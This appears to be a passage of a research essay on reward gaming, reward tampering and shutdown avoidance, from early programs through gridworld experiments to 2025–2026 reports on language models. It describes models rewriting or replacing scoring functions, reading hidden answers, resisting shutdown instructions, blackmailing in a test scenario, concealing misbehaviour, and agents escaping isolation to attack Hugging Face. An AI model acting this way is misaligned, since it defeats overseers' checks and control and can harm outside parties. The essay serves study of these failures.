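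Lenat found this kind of trick especially hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added to it. One of them had already exploited this access, so he finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. Fifteen years later, Sutton and Barto's textbook drew a similar boundary, but as a matter of definition.

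Lenat called H59's behavior a strange "bug" and gave it one paragraph in a paper of almost 40 pages. The next paragraph describes a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem. Eurisko could evidently rewrite itself without acquiring any tendency to protect what it had written.

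Most of Eurisko's changes to its own workings were useless or harmful. Lenat reports that its attempts to modify the code that controlled it always caused bugs. When it studied programming, it learned to overwrite basic elements of Lisp, the language it ran in, which destroyed its environment. Unlike H59, which raised its own worth, the heuristics that made these changes gained nothing from them.

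### A repair program that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by digital evolution. A user supplies a set of tests, and the more tests an altered program passes, the more copies of it go into the next generation. In one trial, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. This is gaming because the test worked exactly as written.

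Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected them, they found that the programs were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran. The test function then had nothing to compare outputs with, so it gave a perfect score to that program and all its peers.

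Both cases involve the same search method, and the program that deleted the files wasn't more intelligent than the one that returned an empty list. Deletion was possible because the programs under test could change the disk that held the answers, and a random edit was enough to cause it.

Every program then got a perfect score, so the deletion gave the program responsible no advantage over the others. Selection could hardly have favored deletion, so the event was closer to an accident than to a learned strategy. If the researchers had restored the files before each test, only the programs that deleted them would have scored perfectly without doing the work, and deletion would have spread. Restoring the environment between trials therefore doesn't prevent tampering if a program can reach the checker before the checker produces a score.

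The researchers responded by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain operations, and GenProg went on to produce working repairs. Lehman and colleagues call the episode "creative mischief" and group it with the empty list and Sims's falling creatures as examples of badly chosen fitness functions. They do not distinguish gaming a test from tampering with it. Here the test also needed protection, but a reader could easily conclude from their account that better tests would have been enough.

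*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested that dangerous reward hacking might require a fairly sophisticated agent, which could explain why so few people had studied the problem. Eurisko and GenProg show that tampering itself takes no sophistication, but the suggestion remains plausible for dangerous tampering. Lenat had difficulty finding a safeguard that Eurisko's heuristics couldn't alter, but people corrected both systems, and neither system tried to hide what it had done or prevent the repair.

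### Organisms that played dead

In research published in 2001, Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. They had no fitness function, so those that copied themselves fastest became common. He wanted to stop them from getting faster so that he could study how well they withstood mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

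Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them, so they appeared harmless and survived. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms then began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, and a mutant that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by monitoring copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

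Of these accidents, this one came closest to shutdown avoidance. The organisms were spared deletion because they behaved differently during a test than afterward, but they didn't foresee deletion or interfere with the system that carried it out. Ofria's procedure removed organisms that revealed their speed and left those that didn't, and the survivors multiplied. Deletion could shape their behavior because the rest of the population kept evolving.

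GenProg produced a weaker example. When its users limited how much processor time a program could use, it evolved programs that slept forever and so used none. Some game-playing programs also affected when their games ended. PlayFun paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose, and an agent playing Road Runner killed its own character at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. Both were responding to their games' rules for scoring and losing, and losing a game doesn't switch off the program playing it.

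### Why simulators hide tampering

An agent in a gridworld that chooses among four moves at each of 100 steps has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. Unless the simulator has a bug that allows it, none of these sequences changes the code that calculates the reward. A more intelligent agent would choose better among the same sequences but wouldn't gain any new ones. More generally, Everitt and colleagues state that tampering can occur when the reward is computed in the same environment where the agent acts. Most simulators follow the textbook convention, which rules this out.

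Short episodes remove much of the incentive that might remain. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.6 per step by honest work, and could earn 1 per step after spending 200 unrewarded steps getting control of its camera. In an episode of $T$ steps, tampering pays only if

$$T - 200 > 0.6\,T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T > 500$$

Cleaning earns more than tampering in a 300-step episode (180 against 100) but less over a lifetime of 10,000 steps (6,000 against 9,800). If the experimenter resets the room after each episode, the robot loses control of the camera and has to start again. Gaming often brings reward much sooner. The boat earned points on its first lap of the lagoon, and Sims's creatures needed less than ten seconds to fall over.

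A weak learner may also fail to find a form of tampering that is possible and worthwhile. If the tampering requires ten exact moves in a row, with no reward until the last, an agent choosing among four moves at random has about one chance in a million of making them on any one attempt. A more intelligent agent that understood how cameras work could plan the ten moves without first making them by chance.

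Shutdown is even further from the agent's experience. The experimenter typically ends an episode after a fixed number of steps or when the task is complete, and later stops the whole program. The simulated world contains no off switch, so nothing the agent does can make shutdown more or less likely. The agent also couldn't learn of the danger by trial and error, because its learning ends when the program stops for good.

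The programs that tampered could reach the material used to grade them. Eurisko's heuristics could edit the records that determined their worth, and GenProg's programs ran on a computer that also held the correct answers. Lenat and GenProg's users removed this access as soon as it caused trouble, and someone training a simulated robot to walk had no reason to provide it. Decades later, developers gave language models similar access to the files and code used to grade them.

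## Experiments built to test for tampering and shutdown avoidance

Reinforcement learning agents in simulators had not tampered with their rewards, either because they were too weak or because they had no way to do so. From 2016, a few researchers tested these explanations by putting the reward process inside the simulated world, where an agent could alter it. Simple learners then tampered readily. Tests of shutdown avoidance gave more mixed results, which depended on the learning rule and, for language models, on the wording of the instructions.

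A designed test can show that a failure is possible and identify conditions that produce it. But the experimenter creates the opportunity for the failure, so the result can't show that people would encounter it in ordinary work.

### A square that pays too much

One of the first tests used a scaled-down AIXI. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis supervised by Jan Leike and Hutter, presented software that runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent searches a gridworld for a dispenser of reward. A blue square in the gridworld lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent plans only six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the blue square is within six steps. It then heads straight for the square and afterward does nothing useful.

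Ring and Orseau's prediction therefore holds for a planner with a very short horizon. But the test was easy, because wireheading offered a larger reward than anything else in the environment. Aslanides considered it the most rational choice for a reward-maximizer almost by definition.

He also tried the knowledge-seeking agents that Ring and Orseau had hoped would resist the delusion box. Two of his three versions got stuck at a source of random noise, because they valued observations they couldn't predict and noise never becomes predictable. The third version valued observations only for what it could learn from them about the world, and it explored normally, so small differences in how a designer defines "knowledge" evidently matter.

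Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what happens to ordinary learners when the reward they see is sometimes wrong. Their model adds one thing to a standard reinforcement learning problem, a corruption function $C_s$ that can alter the reward in state $s$ before it reaches the agent:

$$\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$$

The true reward $\dot r$ reflects what the designers want, and $\hat r$ is the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reports the maximum reward.

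The first result is that no agent can be sure of doing well if the reward corruption could take any form. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. In one possible world, both readings are correct. In another, the sensor reports 1 minus the true reward, so the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 0.4. The robot has the same experience in both worlds, so it must follow the same policy in both, though the shower is better in one and baking in the other.

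If the agent stands in the shower, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.4 per step in the second. If it bakes, the losses are reversed. The safest choice is to divide its time equally and lose 0.2 per step in either world, which is half of what the worst policy loses. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, no policy can cut the worst-case loss below half of the largest possible loss.

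They then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the world has no traps, and that there are many ways to earn a good reward. Even so, an agent that treats its observed reward as evidence about the true reward can miss almost all the true reward it could have earned. It settles on one promising value of the observed reward, and in the worst case the state that offers this value is corrupt. This limits what designers can expect from value reinforcement learning, which treats reward as evidence, unless they know more about how that evidence can be wrong.

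One remedy is to let the agent check its rewards against other sources. Suppose at most one state gives false reports, and the robot can ask about the shower's reward from three different rooms. At least two of the answers must be true, so it can go with the majority. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't do this, because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. Everitt and colleagues think that learning from stories, or from a supervisor's ratings in the laboratory, would allow enough checking in many realistic cases.

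The other remedy is quantilization, in which the agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this agent loses no more than about 0.06 per step under the same easy conditions.

The experiment used a small gridworld in which the agent observed a reward of 1 on one corrupt square whose true reward was 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, which the agent observed correctly, and every empty square gave 0.1. The world never reset. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Softmax Q-learning, in the table, picks actions at random but favors those with higher estimated values.

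| Agent | Observed reward, one goal | True reward, one goal | Observed reward, four goals | True reward, four goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The corrupt square gave only a ninth more reward than a goal square, yet Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms in the field, spent nearly all its time there. It needed only enough random moves to find the square, not a plan or an understanding of sensors.

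The quantilizing agents did better, but their results only partly matched the theory. Both thresholds should select the same squares, because every goal and the corrupt square are above 0.8 and all other squares are below 0.2. With four goals, a random pick among the five selected squares should give a true reward of 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72, and both agents came close. With one goal, a random pick should give 0.45. The agent with the lower threshold came fairly close to that, but the one with the higher threshold got almost nothing.

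It is debatable whether Q-learning tampered in this experiment. The corrupt square could represent a broken sensor, a hijacked reward channel or the lagoon in the boat race, all of which Everitt and colleagues intended their model to cover. The learner's calculation is the same in each case. But the agent didn't alter anything, since the square was corrupt from the start. Everitt and colleagues left corruption that an agent can influence, such as a delusion box it builds around itself, for future work.

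### A bucket and some blocks

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small environments, each meant to isolate one safety problem. The agent sees a reward but never sees a separate performance score, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, in these environments. Rainbow is an extension of Q-learning that uses a neural network, while A2C adjusts its policy directly and learns from the actions it actually takes.

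In the tomato-watering environment, the agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its square. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent steps onto a square with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every plant looks watered to it. This is self-delusion, although Leike and colleagues list it under reward gaming.

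Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. Each had a million steps to learn. Rainbow began by moving entirely at random and reduced its random moves to 1% only after 900,000 steps, so on a floor no larger than ten squares by ten, it was almost certain to find the bucket. Turner doubts that real agents explore this thoroughly, and the result doesn't contradict him, because it shows only what happens when a learner does.

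Leike and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst-performing quarter of runs because A2C's training was unstable. If those were the runs with the lowest reward, the agent may never have learned to use the bucket in some of them. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents do when they succeed in maximizing reward than of how often they succeed.

One could object that the test is unfair because the agent can't know that the bucket is a trick. For all it can tell, the bucket is a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. Leike and colleagues accept that the agents did what their designers had built them to do. They set the problem up this way because they wanted agents that follow the intention behind a reward, and they thought designers could achieve this by giving an agent other sources of information about what people want.

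The bucket was still a special square that the experimenters had added to falsify observations. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed this artificial feature. Its simulated three-dimensional world obeys ordinary physics and has no protected channel for reward. A program that knows the correct reward records it by moving a block, and the agent reads its reward from the distance between that block and a second one, the base.

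To report a reward of 1, the program puts the movable block one unit from where the base originally stood. If the agent has dragged the base ten units in the other direction, the agent reads a reward of 11. Every later reward will also read ten units too high, because the program still measures from the base's original position. Moving the other block changes the reading only until the program repositions that block for the next reward.

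The agent's task was to collect apples. Small ones were worth 1, and a large one worth 10 was behind a door that the agent could unlock. Three agents received different kinds of feedback through the blocks:

- The first received the reward for what it had just done. It went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.
- The second received advice on how good each possible action was, and took the action with the best advice at each step. It collected apples as intended until an apple brought it close to a block, and then it picked up the block.
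- The third received demonstrations of what to do and copied them. It collected apples and left the blocks alone.

The second agent is the most informative. It considered only the effect of its next action, so it had no reason to cross a room to tamper, but it did tamper when a single action was enough. A designer who relies on short-sightedness therefore has to keep the reward process away from wherever the agent works, which is difficult if the feedback comes from a person the agent has to talk to.

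Kumar and colleagues describe this behavior without giving rates. They can measure the difference between the value an agent reads and the value the program wrote, but they can't tell whether the agent moved a block to change its reward or bumped into it by accident. They recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), used an agent with a protected reward as its baseline. It also tested a design in which the agent asks for approval of one action while it takes another. An agent that pushes a block then gets no inflated approval for the push, because the approval applies to the action it asked about.

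### What the test designers already knew

Most of these experiments came from people who had worked on AIXI. Hutter, Everitt, Orseau and Legg co-wrote the paper on corrupted rewards, and its experiment ran on Aslanides's software. Everitt, Orseau and Legg also worked on the gridworlds with Leike, and Everitt and Legg worked on REALab. Leike and colleagues identify the problem in their tomato garden as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, though the garden developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord.

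This is good evidence that the theory of optimal agents led to experiments, but weaker evidence that the experiments needed the theory. Q-learning was well known by the early 1990s, and anyone using it could have added a faulty square to a gridworld and watched the agent settle there. None of these tests used an agent with unlimited computation, and the learner with the least foresight was among those that tampered most reliably. Researchers from the AIXI tradition contributed the idea of putting the reward within the agent's reach and a reason to expect that this would affect the agent's behavior.

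The tests also partly support the claim that small experiments rarely showed tampering. A researcher who used only standard simulators would have missed it, but a small change to a simulator would have revealed it within a day. Whether an experiment showed tampering therefore depended less on its scale than on where its designer had put the reward.

### The tomato garden as text

Researchers have since tested language models in the same gridworlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) wanted a cheap, repeatable way to study reward hacking, since most recent examples came from large commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. They cite earlier work on such behavior, including *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study of reward tampering in language models by Carson Denison and co-authors. Çağatan and Zhao presented each gridworld as a pattern of characters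 and gave the model a list of moves, without describing the objective or the rewards. Each of four models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Score for tomatoes that looked watered | Score for tomatoes really watered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first three models evidently spent some time under the bucket. The fourth apparently never did, and it watered the most tomatoes. But the highest possible scores were about 55 for apparent watering and 15 for real watering, so none of the models came close to exploiting the bucket fully or to watering the tomatoes well.

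Çağatan and Zhao treat the gap between the two scores as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gap is weak evidence that the models did this deliberately. Nobody had told them that their task was to water tomatoes, and they received no training in the garden, so reward had not shaped their behavior there. A model that walked onto an unfamiliar symbol to find out what the symbol did would produce the same gap.

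Çağatan and Zhao checked for this kind of confusion in one environment, a gridworld version of the boat race. Without instructions, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 on the hidden measure of progress around the track. When they told it to complete laps, it scored 22.0. The best model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48.4 without instructions. One sentence of instruction therefore closed more than half the gap between the two models, though Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear prompts were not the main problem. They did not run this check on the tomato garden.

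Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are stronger. They used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. After training, the two largest models earned a visible reward of about 22 in the boat race by stepping back and forth over one arrow, while their progress around the track ended near 0. Çağatan and Zhao also tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a more precise way of crediting individual steps, but none of these solved the problem in the environments where they were tested.

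They attribute the failure to the models' competence. A language model can read the map, so it goes straight to the nearest reward and never happens to complete a lap. Turner argued that limited exploration could keep an agent from learning to tamper. Here, limited exploration kept the agent using the loophole, because it found the loophole before the intended behavior. An agent that explores little will keep doing whatever it tries first, so its safety depends on whether the intended behavior or the loophole is easier to find.

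But the boat race is a case of gaming. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model in the tomato garden or the off-switch environment, so their work doesn't show whether the same training would teach a language model to falsify its observations.

### Off switches in simulation

In the off-switch gridworld, the shortest path to the goal crosses a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but using it takes a detour. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

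*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the gridworlds, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12.

| | Direct route | Detour to the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return without an interruption | 42 | 38 |
| Return with an interruption | −100 | Cannot happen |
| Average return | −29 | 38 |

A reward-maximizer should press the button, which is worth 67 points on average, but Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that would ignore it. Their hidden score counts only the episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, 42 to 38.

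A2C learned to press the button that disables interruptions and Rainbow did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory of safe interruptibility predicted. The simulator interrupts the agent by replacing "left", the move toward the goal, with "up", which leaves the agent in place. Rainbow attributes the failure to "up", so it has no incentive to press the button.

To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow slightly so that it recorded the move the simulator carried out. If it had recorded the move the agent proposed, Rainbow would have learned that "left" fails half the time, and it would have had the same reason as A2C to press the button. Whether an agent appears to resist interruption can therefore depend on which move is recorded, and an experimenter who didn't know the theory might have drawn the wrong lesson from either outcome.

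This indifference has a drawback, which another gridworld shows. A flask of whisky there gives the agent a reward of 5 but makes it choose its actions at random nine times out of ten, so it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow that used the Sarsa rule learned to avoid it. Ordinary Rainbow calculates as though all its future actions will be perfect, so it disregards both the whisky's effect on those actions and an operator's overrides.

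These two environments test the theory directly. The agents were small and the tasks trivial, but the results matched the theory's predictions about which algorithm would avoid interruption and why. They also confirm that shutdown avoidance doesn't require great intelligence. A2C's network had only two layers of 100 units, and it learned to disable its own off switch because doing so earned it more reward.

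Çağatan and Zhao's tests of language models gave a misleading result here. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, almost exactly what the direct route earns. Its average visible reward was −1.6, while an agent that always took the direct route would average ½ × 42 − ½ × 50 = −4 under their 50-step limit. The model had evidently walked through the interruption square repeatedly without touching the button.

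Its written reasoning shows that this happened because the model mistook the letter marking the interruption square for an item it could collect. It walked onto the square and, after the interruption, concluded that it must have picked the item up. It didn't know it had been interrupted, so it hadn't accepted interruption. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 on the same measure, close to the minimum of −50, so it rarely reached the goal. Neither score measures how these models would treat an off switch they recognized.

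### Telling a language model that it will shut down

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of arguments about catastrophic risk, discusses two later experiments that made the shutdown explicit. In the better-known one, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The experimenters had written the scenario so that blackmail was a possible way to avoid shutdown, so the result shows that a model can behave like this but gives little evidence of how often it would.

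Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish the most comprehensive test so far. The researchers asked 13 leading models to solve a list of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

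When the user's prompt told the model to comply with shutdown, GPT-5's shutdown resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, and 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

Thorstad finds the high rates in the first condition unsurprising. The models had a task to finish, and nothing suggested that the shutdown had any purpose except to interrupt it. This reasoning is close to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. But an obedient assistant might also avoid shutdown if it thought the user cared more about the answers than about the script.

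Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this ambiguity. Starting from the stricter shutdown instructions, they told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next task. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

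The second variation is especially useful for distinguishing motives. A survival-seeking model should have resisted more strongly once it learned that the shutdown was permanent. The models stopped resisting, which fits the view that they had been unsure which of two instructions took priority, and doesn't fit Ring and Orseau's survival agent. A cautious survival-seeker might comply whenever it expected resistance to fail, much as Cohen expects weak agents to avoid visible tampering. But it should then have complied in the first condition too, and these models mostly didn't.

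Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude much about catastrophe from Schlatter and his co-authors' results. The task involved no serious harm, the evidence comes from one study of one task, clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown, and most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. The last reason applies only when the prompt asked for compliance, where Grok 4 was the exception. Without that request, three models from two companies resisted nearly every time, and people who write instructions for AI systems won't always remember to mention shutdown.

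Ambiguity also doesn't explain everything Grok 4 did. It resisted shutdown in two-thirds of the trials where the prompt instructed it to allow shutdown even if that meant not finishing its task, an instruction that leaves little room for misreading. It may have given the task too much weight, or it may not have understood that it had to request another problem to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's first variation suggests the second explanation. Either way, an operator's system would have kept running after a plain instruction to let itself be stopped.

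## Chance findings in large-scale training and use

Anyone who tests for tampering has to give the agent a way to interfere with its reward process. Companies that train language models to write software often do this unintentionally, because the model runs code on the same machine as the program that grades it. From 2025, developers and outside evaluators reported tampering by language models that they had found while doing other work, mostly measuring or improving the models' abilities.

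### Models that rewrote their own tests

Most of the examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR, a research organization, measures how well AI models carry out long software and research tasks. It had tried to make its tasks hard to cheat on, but it ran them to measure what the models could do.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The scoring program timed o3's program and compared its output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program found this stored answer, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another attempt, o3 redefined equality so that any output matched the correct answer. When METR asked o3 to solve programming contest problems, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

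Redefining equality and replacing the scoring function are tampering. One short program copied the stored answer, which is gaming because the comparison still works as designed, and also disabled the timing, which is tampering. METR calls all of this reward hacking and doesn't separate gaming from tampering in its rates.

METR found that o3's rate of reward hacking varied widely between sets of tasks. The model reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran o3 on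 them with different supporting software.

METR noticed the RE-Bench cases because some scores were suspiciously high. Its staff then read every run on the affected tasks and found many more attempts, most of which had failed and so had not produced suspicious scores. HCAST scores can't go above 1, so METR had a second language model read those transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to check. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, both found the same two cases, the second model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. METR therefore thinks its totals may be significant underestimates.

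Ambiguous instructions explained much of the shutdown resistance in designed tests, but they don't explain o3's cheating well. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR tried several prompts, with 20 runs each. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), reproduces some of the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. When the prompt also asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. That is a difference of three runs, which could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR concedes that the scenario probably looked contrived.

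METR doesn't train the models it tests, so a high score brought o3 no reward. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where a high score did bring reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers that weren't there, as a habit would lead it to do. This fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever the model was doing. The cheating is weaker evidence that o3 wanted reward, since a reward-seeker that knew it could earn none would have had no reason to cheat. But o3 may not have known that it was being tested rather than trained.

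### Exploits that training reinforced

Outside evaluators rarely see training itself, so evidence about it comes mostly from developers. In a 2025 report, METR mentions OpenAI's finding that when it trained models not to exploit a task, they sometimes learned to cheat in ways that were harder for a monitor to detect. This happens because subtle cheating can earn more reward than either crude cheating or honest work. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.4, while cheating earns 1 if the monitor misses it and nothing if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 90% of crude cheating and 20% of subtle cheating, crude cheating earns 0.1 on average and subtle cheating earns 0.8. METR recommended using the monitor to find faults in the scoring function and fixing them, without punishing the model.

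OpenAI gave a fuller account of such exploits in its August 2026 technical report on its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning from millions of training and evaluation runs for similar behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to reach the hidden library and copied it into its answer. The copy earned a high reward, which reinforced the behavior.

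In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself control of the machine and changed the time from there. It received a reward for this too.

The copied library is a case of gaming, even though the agent crossed a barrier to get it, because the grader compared the answer with the library as it was designed to. The social media post is harder to classify because the agent achieved the result the task described, but did so by taking control of something nobody had offered it.

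OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It attributes the probing partly to broken tasks, which an agent could not complete as intended. Most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. OpenAI says it had fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed, but it discovered these examples only because it went back to look for them.

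MIRI describes a simpler case of gaming in training, which OpenAI reported in April 2026. A reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the language models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, and several models came to mention creatures too often.

### A measurement that cheating spoiled

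METR (2026) had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated so often. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and normally counts cheating as failure.

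The result can depend heavily on this choice. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times.

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
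| As success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the example, the model's time horizon is below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 16 hours if METR discards the cheating runs, and above 16 hours if cheating counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of its three estimates reliable.

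GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Both are gaming, because the model used secret information about the scoring but left the scoring unchanged. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. This can include tampering, but METR doesn't say how often tampering occurred.

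METR also observed the model concealing misbehavior, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that this behavior was easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But it warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. However, it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

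### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

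OpenAI discovered the attack only after it had happened. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate an ExploitGym run, and the next day it found evidence connecting its agents to Hugging Face. There had been earlier warnings. On June 27, staff following up a different alert found ExploitGym agents using the same kind of improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

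OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

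Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Persistence and impossible tasks together therefore made the behavior more likely.

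### Why the agents wanted to understand the scorer

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI wrote in August that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

By their account, the agents had worked out within hours of setting up the message board how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But the agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts, the records of their actions, and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how to get past this check.

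OpenAI had never included that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received perfect scores just by submitting the flags they had calculated, which would have been gaming. Instead, they spent days trying to tamper with a scorer they had partly imagined.

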